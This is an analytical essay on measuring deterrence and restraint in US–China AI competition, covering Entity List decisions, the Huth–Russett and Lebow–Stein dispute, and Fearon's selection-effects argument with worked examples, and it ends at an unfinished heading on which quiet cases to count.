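# How to Assess Deterrence and Restraint in AI Competition When Only Escalations Are Observed

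## Why successful deterrence leaves no event to study

Deterrence means preventing an action by the prospect of the response it would bring. The idea is old, but its theory took shape during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear forces to dissuade the other from attacking. Analysts now also apply it to other rivalries, including the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). China depends on American chip technology and the United States depends on Chinese rare earth minerals, and each can withhold what the other needs. Successful deterrence is hard to study because the deterred action never happens. An attack or a trade ban enters the public record, but a government that considered one and held back because it expected retaliation may leave no record.

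The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from several US government departments, decides which foreign organisations to add to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to a listed organisation, and the government will probably refuse it. On 16 January 2025 the Commerce Department published the committee's decision to list the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and nine related companies, stating in the Federal Register (2025) that they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. The committee also approved the listing of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, in 2025, but Commerce held the decision back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). When the department next added names, in November 2026, they were the Singapore cloud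 company Megaspeed and six firms linked to it, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. A database compiled from published rules therefore has an entry for Zhipu but none for DeepSeek, and people outside the government know about the DeepSeek decision only because someone talked to a journalist.

### The terms

Here, a move is an action by a state or company that could provoke a rival. Restraint means not making a move that the actor had the means to make, whatever the reason. Deterrence is restraint caused by the response the actor expects from another party. If Commerce kept DeepSeek off the list because it feared that China would cut off rare earths, it was deterred, but if it did so because its lawyers doubted the evidence, it showed restraint without being deterred. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what Commerce would have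 done if it had expected no response from China, which a list of events can't show.

Scholars divide deterrence by its timing. General deterrence prevents any challenge from being made, a challenge being the first visible threat or step against the existing state of affairs. Immediate deterrence is the attempt, once a challenge has come, to stop the challenger from going further. Suppose that Washington announces a new chip rule and Beijing threatens to halt mineral exports if Washington extends the rule to more companies. Beijing is then attempting immediate deterrence. Had American officials foreseen the mineral ban and never announced the rule, general deterrence would have worked. (A demand that Washington withdraw the rule would be compellence, the attempt to make someone act, which most theorists consider harder.)

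Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* that when a crisis erupts, general deterrence has already failed. They analysed all 300 international crises from 1963 to 2019. This sample suits their question about how states behave once a crisis has begun, but it contains no case in which general deterrence held. It also has a selection effect, a distortion that arises when what brings a case into the sample also influences its outcome.

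A threat's credibility is how likely the challenger thinks the other side is to carry it out. Beardsley and colleagues trace this belief to the capability to impose costs and the resolve to bear them. Since the belief is the challenger's, the threatening side's speeches are only indirect evidence of it.

The last two terms describe what an analyst should count. An opportunity is an occasion when an actor had a plausible motive and the means to make a given move, whether or not it did. A dropped move is one that the actor prepared or seriously considered but did not make. The DeepSeek listing is a dropped move for now, but if Commerce publishes it later, it should be reclassified as a delay.

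### The rule of anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described the general form of this problem in 1937. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official of the British Foreign Office, had remarked that he could think of only one instance, a quarrel over Venezuela, in which public opinion had forced the office to change its policy. This implied that public opinion had little influence. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked how constantly officials asked themselves how Parliament and the public would react to each step. Because they usually judged correctly, they seldom had to reverse course. Friedrich's most serious example was Lord Grey, the foreign secretary, who hesitated to make Britain's position clear before the First World War because he feared the reaction of the Liberal public.

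Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. If an observer sees one decision reversed under pressure from a group, that group has probably also influenced many other decisions that nobody had to reverse. The rule is useful because it makes a rare visible reversal a reason to look for influence that is common but hard to see. But it can't be used to estimate how common that influence is, and a careless user could invoke it to claim hidden influence wherever no reaction is visible.

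Dropped moves also reveal only part of what deterrence prevents, because officials write less down the more thoroughly they anticipate a response. The DeepSeek listing had passed through a committee before it was dropped. But an official who feels sure that fear of Beijing will kill a proposal may never write it, which leaves no draft to leak.

### Six explanations for a quiet period

When no move appears, deterrence is one explanation among six, and each of the others has its counterpart in AI.

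An actor that does not escalate may have had no motive to. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller considers why a state might attack a rival's effort to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. He argues that the decision would depend on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. By the same reasoning, a government that thinks its rival is decades away from such a system has little reason to attack, so its inaction does not show whether anyone's threats worked.

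The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the Entity List, may have lacked the means to act. Reuters reports a wider problem at the bureau, which many observers see as unable to act or issue new rules. Early in 2025 the bureau promised to replace a Biden-era regulation on worldwide access to American AI chips, but by June 2026 it had published no replacement. When an office issues no rule, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether it was unable to or afraid to. The bureau was not entirely unable to act, however, since new controls on chip shipments to five countries took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

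Sometimes observers see no escalation because it happened in secret. Mueller notes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination could all remain covert, which makes it hard to threaten the culprit with punishment. The engineers of a sabotaged AI project might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. Secrecy also makes partial deterrence harder to assess. An actor deterred from bombing a data centre may corrupt its software instead, a shift to a smaller or less visible move known as displacement. Someone who counts only bombings would then conclude that deterrence had fully succeeded.

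A government may also hold back as part of a bargain. In May 2025 the bureau had drafted a list that included the memory-chip maker CXMT and subsidiaries of two other large Chinese chipmakers, but a recent trade deal between the two countries complicated the timing, according to Reuters' *US eyes placing more Chinese companies on 'entity list'*, citing the Financial Times. A government that withholds a list as its side of a deal gets something in return, while a deterred government only avoids a loss. The two cases are harder to distinguish when what it gets is the other side's promise not to carry out a threat, because an analyst then has to ask whether the threat produced the deal.

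Restraint can also come from cost, doubt, safety concerns or norms, regardless of how a rival might react. In late 2024, American officials planned to sanction only some of the six suppliers to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei that they had earlier considered. The change followed months of deliberation, talks with Japan and the Netherlands, and intense lobbying by American makers of chip equipment, who warned of catastrophic harm to their business, according to Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024). In that account, pressure from allies and domestic industry is enough to explain the narrower plan, without any fear of Beijing.

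The remaining explanation is deterrence. People who spoke to Reuters said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, has sought since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions. This account fits the definition fairly well, since the restraint follows from an expected reaction. But the sources are unnamed, and any who want more listings have a reason to portray their colleagues as timid. "Tensions" could also mean a mineral ban or only a spoiled summit, and the bureau did not directly answer Reuters' question about the missing updates.

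Fear of escalation, a trade deal and a stalled office could all have contributed to the same period without additions to the Entity List, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

### Two opposite errors

An analyst who studies only crises may conclude that threats never work, because in every case somebody made a challenge despite whatever threat was in force. Such a study includes only the failures of general deterrence. The opposite error is to credit deterrence with every quiet year, as governments are tempted to do when they defend the cost of their threats.

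The two errors can be far apart. Suppose that for twenty years a country threatens to answer any ban on chip exports with a ban on minerals.

- In twelve of the years its rival has no wish to ban chip exports, or no legal power to do so.
- In three years the rival imposes the ban anyway.
- In two years it drafts a ban and drops it because its own chipmakers object, as they would have done without any threat.
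- In three years it drafts a ban and drops it for fear of losing the minerals.

The threat succeeded in three of the six years in which it could make a difference, a rate of one half. Only eight of the twenty years were opportunities, and in two of those the chipmakers would have settled the matter on their own. An analyst who looks only at the three bans would score the threat at zero out of three, while one who counts all seventeen years without a ban as successes would score it at 85 per cent. Calculating the correct rate requires knowledge of wishes, legal powers and abandoned drafts, none of which appears in a list of bans.

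### Moves in AI competition, and the quarrel over "arms race"

The moves that matter in AI competition differ greatly in how much evidence they leave. Export controls leave the clearest evidence, because a government normally has to publish them for companies to obey. The rules of November 2026, for instance, require licences for high-end AI chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's hold on rare earths gives Beijing the option of controlling minerals. Sabotage and espionage are meant to stay secret, and outsiders usually depend on the victim's word. Reuters reports that Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, said in 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had illicitly extracted capabilities from Claude to improve their own models. An army may parade a new weapon or hide it for years. Releasing a model also counts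 as a move when it could provoke a rival into releasing its own sooner.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) rejected the common description of AI competition as an arms race. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He then applied Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires nations of roughly comparable capability, with closely interdependent foreign and defence policies, whose rivalry drives abnormal growth in military spending on both sides. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and growth typical of an arms race above 10 per cent, at times as high as 20 to 25. Scharre allowed that the United States and China arguably qualify as a pair, but he argued that their spending on AI does not fit the definition. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5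 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. That figure is a share rather than a growth rate, but even doubling the sum within a year would have added only about 0.7 of a percentage point to the growth of the whole budget.

Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe. He still warned that mere belief in a race could lead armies to field AI systems before testing them properly.

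Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, do describe an AI arms race. They stress that the military and civilian uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. If so, military budgets are a poor measure of the competition, because a commercial data centre may serve an army too. Scharre had anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that private investment would raise the totals, but that most of it does not go into weapons. The two positions differ on whether to count capacity that could become military later, and Scharre's figure for 2020 is in any case too old to settle the matter today. The word "race" is also a problem for the study of restraint because it suggests that each side responds to every step with one of its own. "Competition" leaves open whether they do, which is what the study has to find out.

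### The order of work

The order in which an analyst gathers evidence affects the answer. An analyst who starts with leaked drafts, for example, will collect only opportunities that someone chose to leak. The following order guards against this.

1. State the claim: who refrained from which move, in what period, and whose expected response is supposed to have caused it.
2. List the opportunities, including those on which nothing happened.
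3. Search for dropped moves in drafts, minutes, budgets and testimony.
4. Compare situations that resemble each other except in the strength of the threat.
5. Model the whole sequence of choices, starting with the choice whether to make a challenge at all.
6. Use experiments, wargames and forecasts to observe choices that history did not supply.
7. Report how strongly the evidence favours deterrence over each rival explanation, and which of them it cannot exclude.

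## How a sample of crises reverses the evidence on threats

In the late 1980s two pairs of political scientists studied much the same list of international crises and disagreed about how often threats had worked. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises, or 59 per cent. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein rejected most of the cases they examined and found at most two successes in the remaining ten. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) traced the problem to how crises get onto such a list in the first place, rather than to how to read the historical record, which both pairs thought they were arguing about. When a defender's threat is most believable, most would-be challengers don't act, and the few who do are the hardest to stop. A study of crises can therefore make the threats that prevent the most challenges look least effective.

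### Thirty-four successes or two

Every case on the list concerned extended deterrence, in which a defender tries to protect a third state, the protégé. A crisis qualified when a challenger openly threatened the protégé and the defender answered with a threat of its own. Huth and Russett counted deterrence as a failure if the challenger attacked or if the defender made substantial concessions under the threat of force.

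The two pairs agreed on what deterrence is but disagreed about how to tell whether a challenger had meant to attack. Huth and Russett required that at least one member of the political or military elite was recommending or considering force, and that this showed in the state's actions or announcements. They deliberately avoided judging how serious the challenger was. They said that judging this properly would require rules a researcher could apply without considering how the crisis ended, and that Lebow and Stein had not supplied any.

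In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) thought behaviour was a poor guide to intentions, since governments move troops for many purposes. They searched documents and histories for evidence that the challenger seriously intended to attack and the defender to fight, and dropped cases where they found too little. Fearon quotes their judgments that Germany "never seriously considered attacking France" over Morocco in 1911 and that Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 "was probably a bluff".

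Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946 shows how different the two methods' results could be. Lebow and Stein cited histories that mention no impending attack and treat the pressure as purely diplomatic. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, answered with British intelligence reports of Soviet military movements that March. They argued that these movements, together with Soviet verbal threats, were consistent with a possible intention to use force, and that what Turkish and American officials believed about Soviet plans was irrelevant to the coding. This standard is low enough that a bluff would meet it. But histories written before the Soviet archives opened are weak evidence that no plan of attack existed.

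Sometimes the two pairs of scholars agreed on the events but classified them differently. In 1970 Syrian forces intervened in Jordan and stopped after Israel threatened them. Huth and Russett counted this as a deterrence success because the intervention stayed below their threshold of 200 to 250 deaths. Lebow and Stein called it compellence because Syria had halted an attack already under way.

Huth and Russett also objected that the documents Lebow and Stein wanted do not exist for a number of cases. Their more basic objection was that Lebow and Stein counted a case as deterrence only if the defender had demonstrated its resolve. This makes one of the supposed causes of success a condition for entering the sample. A weak threat that fails is still a failed attempt to deter, and excluding such cases changes the results.

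Lebow and Stein were left with two successes. An American threat kept Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964, and an Egyptian threat briefly kept Israel from attacking Syria in May 1967. Huth and Russett accepted neither, because the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid, whereas their study covered military threats, and Egypt's success lasted a week. If Lebow and Stein were right about the rest, threats made during crises almost never work. Their explanation was psychological: leaders with a strong motive to challenge become biased, and they ignore counterthreats or react to them violently. Fearon explains the same pattern without assuming that leaders are biased.

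### Challenge, counterthreat, decision to act

Classical deterrence theory, which dates from the 1950s, covered whether the challenger attacks and whether the defender then fights. It implies that a more credible threat should deter more often. Fearon added two choices that come before these.

1. The challenger decides whether to make a challenge. This is the test of general deterrence.
2. The defender decides whether to answer with a counterthreat, for example by mobilising troops.
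3. The challenger decides whether to act on its challenge or back down. This is the test of immediate deterrence.
4. If the challenger acts, the defender decides whether to fight.

Huth and Russett's list contains only crises that reached step 3.

Neither side knows at the start how much the other would endure for the issue. A determined state can announce its resolve, but so can an opportunist, a state that wants the gain but would not fight for it. A threat is informative only if making it hurts an opportunist more than a determined state. Fearon argues that a leader who makes a public threat and then retreats faces more criticism at home than one who gives way quietly, and he calls the difference an audience cost. Since opportunists expect to retreat, a public threat is a worse gamble for them. Some of them drop out at each step, so the states still in the crisis at step 3 care more about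 the issue, on average, than those that were weighing a challenge at step 1.

Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, worked this out as a formal game. The status quo is worth 0 to both sides. The defender's value for war is equally likely to be anywhere between −*k* and 0, and only the defender knows it. Conceding the issue is worth −*a* to the defender, so it prefers war to conceding whenever its value for war is higher than −*a*, which happens with probability *a*/*k*. If *k* is 10, the chance that the defender would rather fight is 20 per cent when *a* is 2 and 80 per cent when *a* is 8. As *a*/*k* rises, a challenge becomes less likely. But a challenger that has made one anyway and met a counterthreat never becomes more likely to back down, and can become less likely to.

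Uncertainty is essential here. If each side knew the other's values, a challenger facing a defender who was going to resist would make a threat only if the challenger wanted war, so every counterthreat actually made would fail.

When everyone expects a defender to fight, opportunists leave it alone, and a state that challenges it must want the prize badly. The defender can see this, so it has little reason to bluff, and its counterthreat is a reliable sign that it will fight. But the counterthreat does little to make the challenger back down, because the challenger had allowed for it before starting. A defender that nobody expects to resist much attracts opportunists. It knows its challenger may be one, so it is tempted to bluff, which makes its counterthreat less believable. Even so, the counterthreat often makes the challenger back down, because an opportunist doesn't want to run even a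 moderate risk of war.

Fearon's claim is about a pattern across crises. Within any one crisis, making the counterthreat more credible should still make it more likely to work. Credibility and failure are correlated in the record because both tend to occur when the challenger is strongly motivated.

Fearon's account also explains why Lebow and Stein found so few cases of successful deterrence. They discarded cases in which either side's threat was a poor sign of its intentions. If he is right, those are disproportionately the cases in which an opportunist made a challenge and dropped it when it met resistance, so removing them had to lower the success rate.

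### Two defenders facing the same challengers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the reversal. Two defenders each face 100 states that would like to take something from them. Eighty are opportunists who would rather back down than fight, and twenty are motivated challengers who would fight. For any challenger, an unresisted gain is worth 1, staying out is worth 0, and backing down is worth −0.5. Fighting is worth 0.1 to a motivated challenger. Every challenger knows how likely the defender is to resist.

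If the probability of resistance is *p*, an opportunist's expected payoff from a challenge is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 0.5, or 1 − 1.5*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below two thirds. A motivated challenger's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0.1, or 1 − 0.9*p*, which is positive however likely resistance is.

The credible defender resists 80 per cent of challenges. An opportunist can expect −0.2 from challenging it and stays out, while a motivated state can expect 0.28 and goes ahead. The weak defender resists 20 per cent. The opportunist can expect 0.7 from challenging it and the motivated state 0.82, so all 100 challenge.

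| | Credible defender | Weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| States that stay out | 80 | 0 |
| States that make a challenge | 20 | 100 |
| Challenges the defender resists | 16 | 20 |
| Challengers that then back down | 0 | 16 |
| Success rate among resisted challenges | 0% | 80% |
| Share of all 100 states stopped | 80% | 16% |

A researcher who collects crises as Huth and Russett did sees only the challenges that the defender resisted. In that record, the credible defender fails in all 16 cases, and the weak defender succeeds in 16 of 20. The record omits the 80 states that the credible defender deterred. It also omits the 80 times the weak defender lost without resisting, because a case is coded only if the defender makes a counterthreat.

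The two records together contain 16 successes in 36 crises, or 44 per cent. Suppose a stricter researcher removes the weak defender's crises, judging that its threats were not serious. This discards all 16 successes, so the success rate falls to zero.

The example simplifies a good deal. Nobody bluffs, so a defender that resists always means it. The example therefore shows the effect of challengers' prior expectations, but not Fearon's further point that the weak defender's counterthreats are less believable once made. Challengers know the exact probability of resistance, which real governments have to guess, sometimes badly. Both defenders face the same hundred states, each state decides once, and nobody can settle for half of the prize. Having only two types of challenger also makes the result as stark as possible. If motivation varied by degrees, the credible defender would stop a few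 of its challengers at step 3, and the two success rates would be closer.

Export controls meet Fearon's conditions only in part. If American officials expect Beijing to answer a new chip rule with a mineral ban, they are likely to publish only the rules they value most. Chinese threats made after publication should then mostly fail, even if the prospect of retaliation had already discouraged many other rules. But this selection depends on retreat being politically damaging. Withdrawing a published rule under Chinese pressure would hurt an administration at home, while shelving a draft that nobody has seen would do it almost no harm, so the selection should be stronger among published rules than among drafts.

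### Germany in 1903 and 1914

Fearon compared two crises from Huth and Russett's list in which Germany was the challenger or backed the challenger. In one, which the list dates to 1903, Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts and compensate Germans who had lost property in a civil war. German diplomats had consulted Washington beforehand, and in November 1902 Secretary of State John Hay told them that the United States would regret the use of force but would not oppose it as long as nobody took territory. The United States then concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Theodore Roosevelt and his diplomats issued veiled warnings. Historians still dispute whether these amounted to a proper threat, and Fearon doubted that they were a strong sign of readiness for war with Germany. Germany nevertheless agreed to arbitration.

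In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary's demands on Serbia, and its leaders expected far more trouble. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, privately told his assistant Kurt Riezler that he saw three possible outcomes: a local war with Serbia, a continental war against Russia and France, and a world war that included Britain. He thought the first two were about equally likely and the third less likely. On those estimates, the chance that Russia would fight was at least one half. When Russia's partial mobilisation was reported in Berlin on 30 July, German leaders had little doubt that Russia would fight, but they went ahead anyway. Russia's threat failed even though it was much more credible than the doubtful American threat that had succeeded.

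The contrast fits the theory but can't establish it. Germany presumably cared less about Venezuelan debts than about the survival of its main ally, so it might have backed down over the debts regardless of what it had expected from Washington. The two crises differ in so many respects that comparing them can't separate the effect of prior expectations from that of the stakes.

Fearon found a closer comparison within July 1914, where the challengers were the same and only the expected opponent changed. Austrian and German leaders were almost sure that Serbia would fight, less sure about Russia, and thought British intervention the least likely. Serbia's mobilisation was wholly believable but had no chance of stopping Austria-Hungary, which had already taken it into account. Lord Grey gave a fairly clear British warning on 29 July. The Germans did not entirely believe it, and they thought Britain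 might stay out until it declared war on 4 August. Yet soon after the warning arrived, Bethmann cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint.

By then it was too late, so the claim that an earlier British signal might have worked is a counterfactual. The historian Marc Trachtenberg also argues that news of the Russian mobilisation did more than Grey's warning to prompt Bethmann's cables. Fearon called these comparisons "supportive rather than decisive", partly because the Germans could reasonably think that Russia's decision depended on Britain's.

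### Fearon's test on the 58 crises

In his 1994 article, Fearon reanalyzed Huth and Russett's data, separating what a challenger could know before a crisis from what it learned during one. An alliance between defender and protégé is visible in advance. If the alliance persuades challengers that the defender will fight, it should prevent challenges, and any that still occur should be hard to stop. Any fact known before a crisis that predicts the defender will fight should therefore also predict that the defender's counterthreat will fail.

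Fearon checked how four such facts correlated with the defender's decision to fight in the 24 crises where the counterthreat had failed, and then with the success of the counterthreat in all 58 crises.

| Known before the crisis | Correlation with the defender fighting (24 crises) | Correlation with the counterthreat succeeding (58 crises) |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the protégé | 0.17 | −0.12 |
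| Protégé is close to the defender | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Arms supplied to the protégé | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| Trade with the protégé | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Alliances and proximity predict both that the defender will fight and that its counterthreat will fail, as Fearon expected. Arms supplies also fit his prediction, but with both effects reversed, perhaps because governments sometimes send weapons as a lesser substitute for committing to fight. Trade is the exception, since it predicts that the defender will fight but not that its counterthreat will fail. Fearon suggested that this was either an accident or a sign that challengers overlook trade when judging whether the defender will fight.

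The correlations with success are weak. In a sample of 58, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance, and none does. A logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of an outcome, gives stronger support. Its coefficient for alliances is clearly negative, at −7.27 with a standard error of 3.33. But its coefficient for trade, 0.98 with a standard error of 0.45, is just as clearly positive, which is the wrong sign. The regression also fits nine factors to 58 crises, and such estimates can shift a good deal when a few cases change.

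The pattern for relative strength is more striking. When a minor power challenged a protégé of a major power, the counterthreat succeeded in 18 of 20 crises. In the other 38 crises it succeeded in 16, or 42 per cent (the article misprints the 38 as 34). Fearon suggested that minor powers avoid the vital interests of major ones and probe where they doubt that anyone will respond, as when Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1961, shortly after Kuwait became independent of Britain. If the major power does respond, they withdraw. He thought this more plausible than weak challengers being frightened off by the defender's strength, which they had known about before they began.

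He read the figures on nuclear weapons in the same way. After 1945, counterthreats succeeded in 12 of 15 crises when the defender had nuclear weapons and in 2 of 9 when it did not. A nuclear threat could have persuaded the challenger to stop in at most two of the fifteen, over Berlin in 1948 and the Taiwan Strait islands in 1954–55. Only one of the fifteen nuclear defenders shared a border with the protégé, compared with five of the nine others. Challengers seem to have challenged nuclear powers over distant matters. Nuclear weapons probably had their effect earlier, when challengers chose what to challenge, so it would be a mistake to credit the twelve successes to fear of nuclear retaliation.

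Counterthreats failed more often between states that had confronted each other before, in 22 of 40 crises compared with 2 of the 18 without an earlier confrontation. (The article gives 18 of 40, but the data contain 24 failures in all.) Fearon's explanation is that a state that has met resistance before expects it again, so it challenges the same opponent again only if it is determined. But states that clash repeatedly may just have more serious disputes, which would produce the same figures without any calculation about resistance.

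Given these results, selection explains the 58 crises better than the simple rule that stronger and more committed defenders win, but the results are not an independent test of that explanation. Huth and Russett had already reported in 1984 that alliances were associated with deterrence failure in an earlier version of the data, and had briefly attributed this to selection, so part of the pattern was known before Fearon derived it. Ordinary logistic regression can also mislead when each side chooses in anticipation of what the other will do. *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar 2006) addresses this problem by building the sequence of choices into the statistical model. Most importantly, half of Fearon's hypothesis concerns challenges that were never made, and the 58 crises include no such cases.

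### Alliances before a crisis, and outcomes short of success

Research on alliances has examined that missing half. In *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson defend their earlier conclusion that defence pacts deter conflict, in response to Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers, who doubt that the evidence supports it. If Leeds and Johnson are right, alliances make conflict less likely to start, but in Fearon's regression they make a counterthreat less likely to succeed once a crisis has begun. Fearon predicted this reversal, although the two findings come from different data sets and the first is disputed. The idea that general and immediate deterrence succeed for different reasons is now familiar enough that Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) attribute it simply to existing scholarship.

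Another weakness of the early data was that every crisis had to be coded as a success or a failure. The Munich crisis of 1938 fits neither category well. Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia, and the prospect of war with Britain and France helped to dissuade him, but the two countries also let him have the Sudetenland. Huth and Russett coded the crisis as a failure. Lebow and Stein first coded it as a partial success and later as a failure, although their account of the events did not change. According to Fearon, threats and concessions together averted an imminent attack.

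He concluded more broadly that analysts who look only for attacks that did not happen will miss another way threats can work. Lebow and Stein tended to ask whether the challenger would have attacked without the counterthreat. But a challenger that can get what it wants by pressure has no reason to attack, and without the counterthreat the protégé might have given up much more. A threat can therefore work by reducing how much the protégé concedes, even if an attack was never likely.

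Danilovic (2001), in *Conceptual and Selection Bias Issues in Deterrence*, treated compromise as a third outcome between success and failure. The study used a new data set of extended immediate deterrence from 1895 to 1985, with stricter criteria for what counts as a threat, and framed its hypotheses to allow for prior beliefs that researchers cannot observe. More powerful states were less likely to acquiesce, which Danilovic takes as support for the expected selection effects. Alliances predicted behaviour more reliably than earlier work had assumed. Of the three outcomes, only compromise was strongly related to the balance of power.

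The result for compromise complicates Fearon's figures. He used only two outcomes, so some of the 18 successes of major powers against minor ones may have been settlements in which the challenger got something. If so, relative strength helped to decide what kind of deal the parties reached, and "success" overstates the result. In a later book, *When the Stakes Are High*, Danilovic argued that a major power's stakes in a region shape the inherent credibility of its threats there. Such stakes are usually visible before any crisis, so by Fearon's reasoning they should have most of their effect at step 1, where crisis data can't record it.

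### What case studies can still show

Several books in the 1970s and 1980s compared crises in depth and concluded that rational deterrence theory, which assumes that leaders weigh what they expect to gain and lose from a challenge, had failed. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, rejected that conclusion. They admired the books' generalisations as historical insight but argued that they did not meet the standards for a theory set by the best case-study scholars. As Fearon notes, they were also among those who pointed out that nobody can estimate how often general deterrence succeeds from a sample of its failures. They still considered case studies essential for developing and testing theory.

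*World Politics* printed replies in the same issue. In *Rational Deterrence Theory*, Lebow and Stein (1989) disputed the theory's usual assumptions that states that start crises seek gains and accept risks to get them, are free of domestic constraints, and know whether they are the challenger or the defender. They argued that challengers who take risks for gain are relatively uncommon, and that leaders sometimes calculate as the theory expects but then act against its predictions. This argument does not depend on a success rate, so the selection effect does not refute it. Huth and Russett suspected that Lebow and Stein were mistaking auxiliary assumptions for the core of the theory. A defender could add that the theory predicts what leaders do and need not describe how they think.

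That defence makes the theory less useful for explaining why a particular move did not happen. If the theory makes no claims about reasoning, a correct prediction of restraint does not show that the expected response caused it. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, whose 1974 book had pioneered the comparison of cases, also replied. They wanted the study of deterrence to include positive inducements, or rewards for leaving things as they are.

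Selection can bias statistical studies too. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a report from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute, claims that regressions on large samples cannot escape it. Fearon was less pessimistic. He advised researchers to stop treating crises as a distorted sample of deterrence in general, and instead to treat the decision to challenge and the decision to press on as two points in one sequence, each with its own predictions. His 1994 article did this for the decision to press on, using only crises.

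Case studies can't supply a success rate, but they remain the best source on what leaders expected and feared. Fearon's reading of 1914, for example, relies on Bethmann's estimate of the chance of Russian intervention, which comes from Riezler's diary and could not have come from a table of outcomes. The same kind of evidence can show how a leader decided against a challenge, if somebody wrote it down.

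Both pairs agreed on one remedy, which was to follow the same rivals over time. Lebow and Stein suggested it, and Huth and Russett replied that they had been doing it for two years, treating each year or month of a rivalry as a separate observation. Such a record includes the periods when nobody made a challenge.

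## Stating the claim and listing the opportunities

A month-by-month record of a rivalry includes the quiet periods, but in many quiet months nobody had both a reason and the means to act. To calculate a success rate for deterrence, an analyst has to decide which months to count. That depends on what the threat is supposed to prevent, so the analyst has to state the claim first.

### From a slogan to a claim

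The claim "China's hold on rare earths deters the United States" is too vague to test. If the United States publishes a new chip rule, a defender of the claim can reply that Washington would otherwise have published three. A narrower, testable claim is that between January and June 2026, the US Commerce Department added fewer Chinese chip companies to the Entity List than it would have if it had expected no new Chinese limits on rare earth exports.

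The narrower version names an office because the United States doesn't make decisions as a single body. Congress may pass a chip law in the same month that Commerce shelves a listing. An analyst can name the actor without deciding who started the dispute. Beardsley and colleagues call whichever state triggers a crisis the challenger, regardless of which side wants to change the status quo. This convention is useful for AI competition because each government can describe its own controls as a response to the other's conduct.

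The claim also covers only one move, the listing of companies. If Commerce stops listing companies but refuses more export licences, the claim may be true while the pressure on Chinese firms stays the same. The analyst should therefore write down the likely substitutes in advance and track them too. The claim should be just as specific about the response officials feared, because nobody can check whether they feared "tensions". If they feared Chinese limits on mineral exports, their restraint should weaken as American firms build up stocks or find other suppliers.

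The period should run from the date the actor learned of the threat to an end date fixed before anyone looks at the record. Starting it the day after the last known move guarantees that it begins with no known moves.

The last element is the comparison, since "fewer" has to mean fewer than something. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, distinguished two ways to make it. A researcher can compare actual cases, such as the same office before and after the threat, or argue about what would have happened in a single case without the supposed cause. Researchers with few cases and many possible causes have to use the second method, and Fearon's examples include the literature on why the Third World War did not occur. He found the two methods closely related because regression on many cases also seems to depend on assumptions about what would have happened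 otherwise. An analyst of AI competition will usually need both, and should say which one each conclusion depends on.

### Which pairs of states to include

About 195 states make nearly 19,000 pairs, and in any year most pairs have no quarrel and no means of pursuing one. Miller, in *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets*, describes dyad-year models, in which each observation is one pair of states in one year, as the most common way to study the causes of conflict between states. Researchers may include every pair, only neighbours, or only "politically relevant dyads". A pair usually counts as politically relevant if the two states share a border or at least one is a major power. This is a rough test of whether they have the means to fight, and it doesn't establish whether they have a dispute.

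Quackenbush (2006), in *Identifying Opportunity for Conflict*, argued that the test is inadequate even for means. States can't fight without an opportunity, so a good filter should include every pair that fought, and the existing filters did not. He proposed "politically active" dyads, defined by borders, power status and alliances, and reported that they met this requirement. But a list of all 19,000 pairs would meet it too. The requirement can show that a filter is too narrow but not that it is too wide, and an analyst of deterrence has equal reason to worry about both.

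The choice of pairs also matters for economic rivalry. *The Relevance of Politically Relevant Dyads in the Study of Interdependence* (Benson 2005) examines this choice in research on trade and conflict, where some studies find that trade dependence reduces disputes and others find that it increases them. In AI competition, a shared border is a poor guide to whether one country has the means to act against another. A better filter would include a pair if the two have a dispute and one side can either withhold something the other needs or reach its computer systems. China and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, would pass this filter although they are far apart. Companies would need their own similar filter.

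### Which quiet cases count

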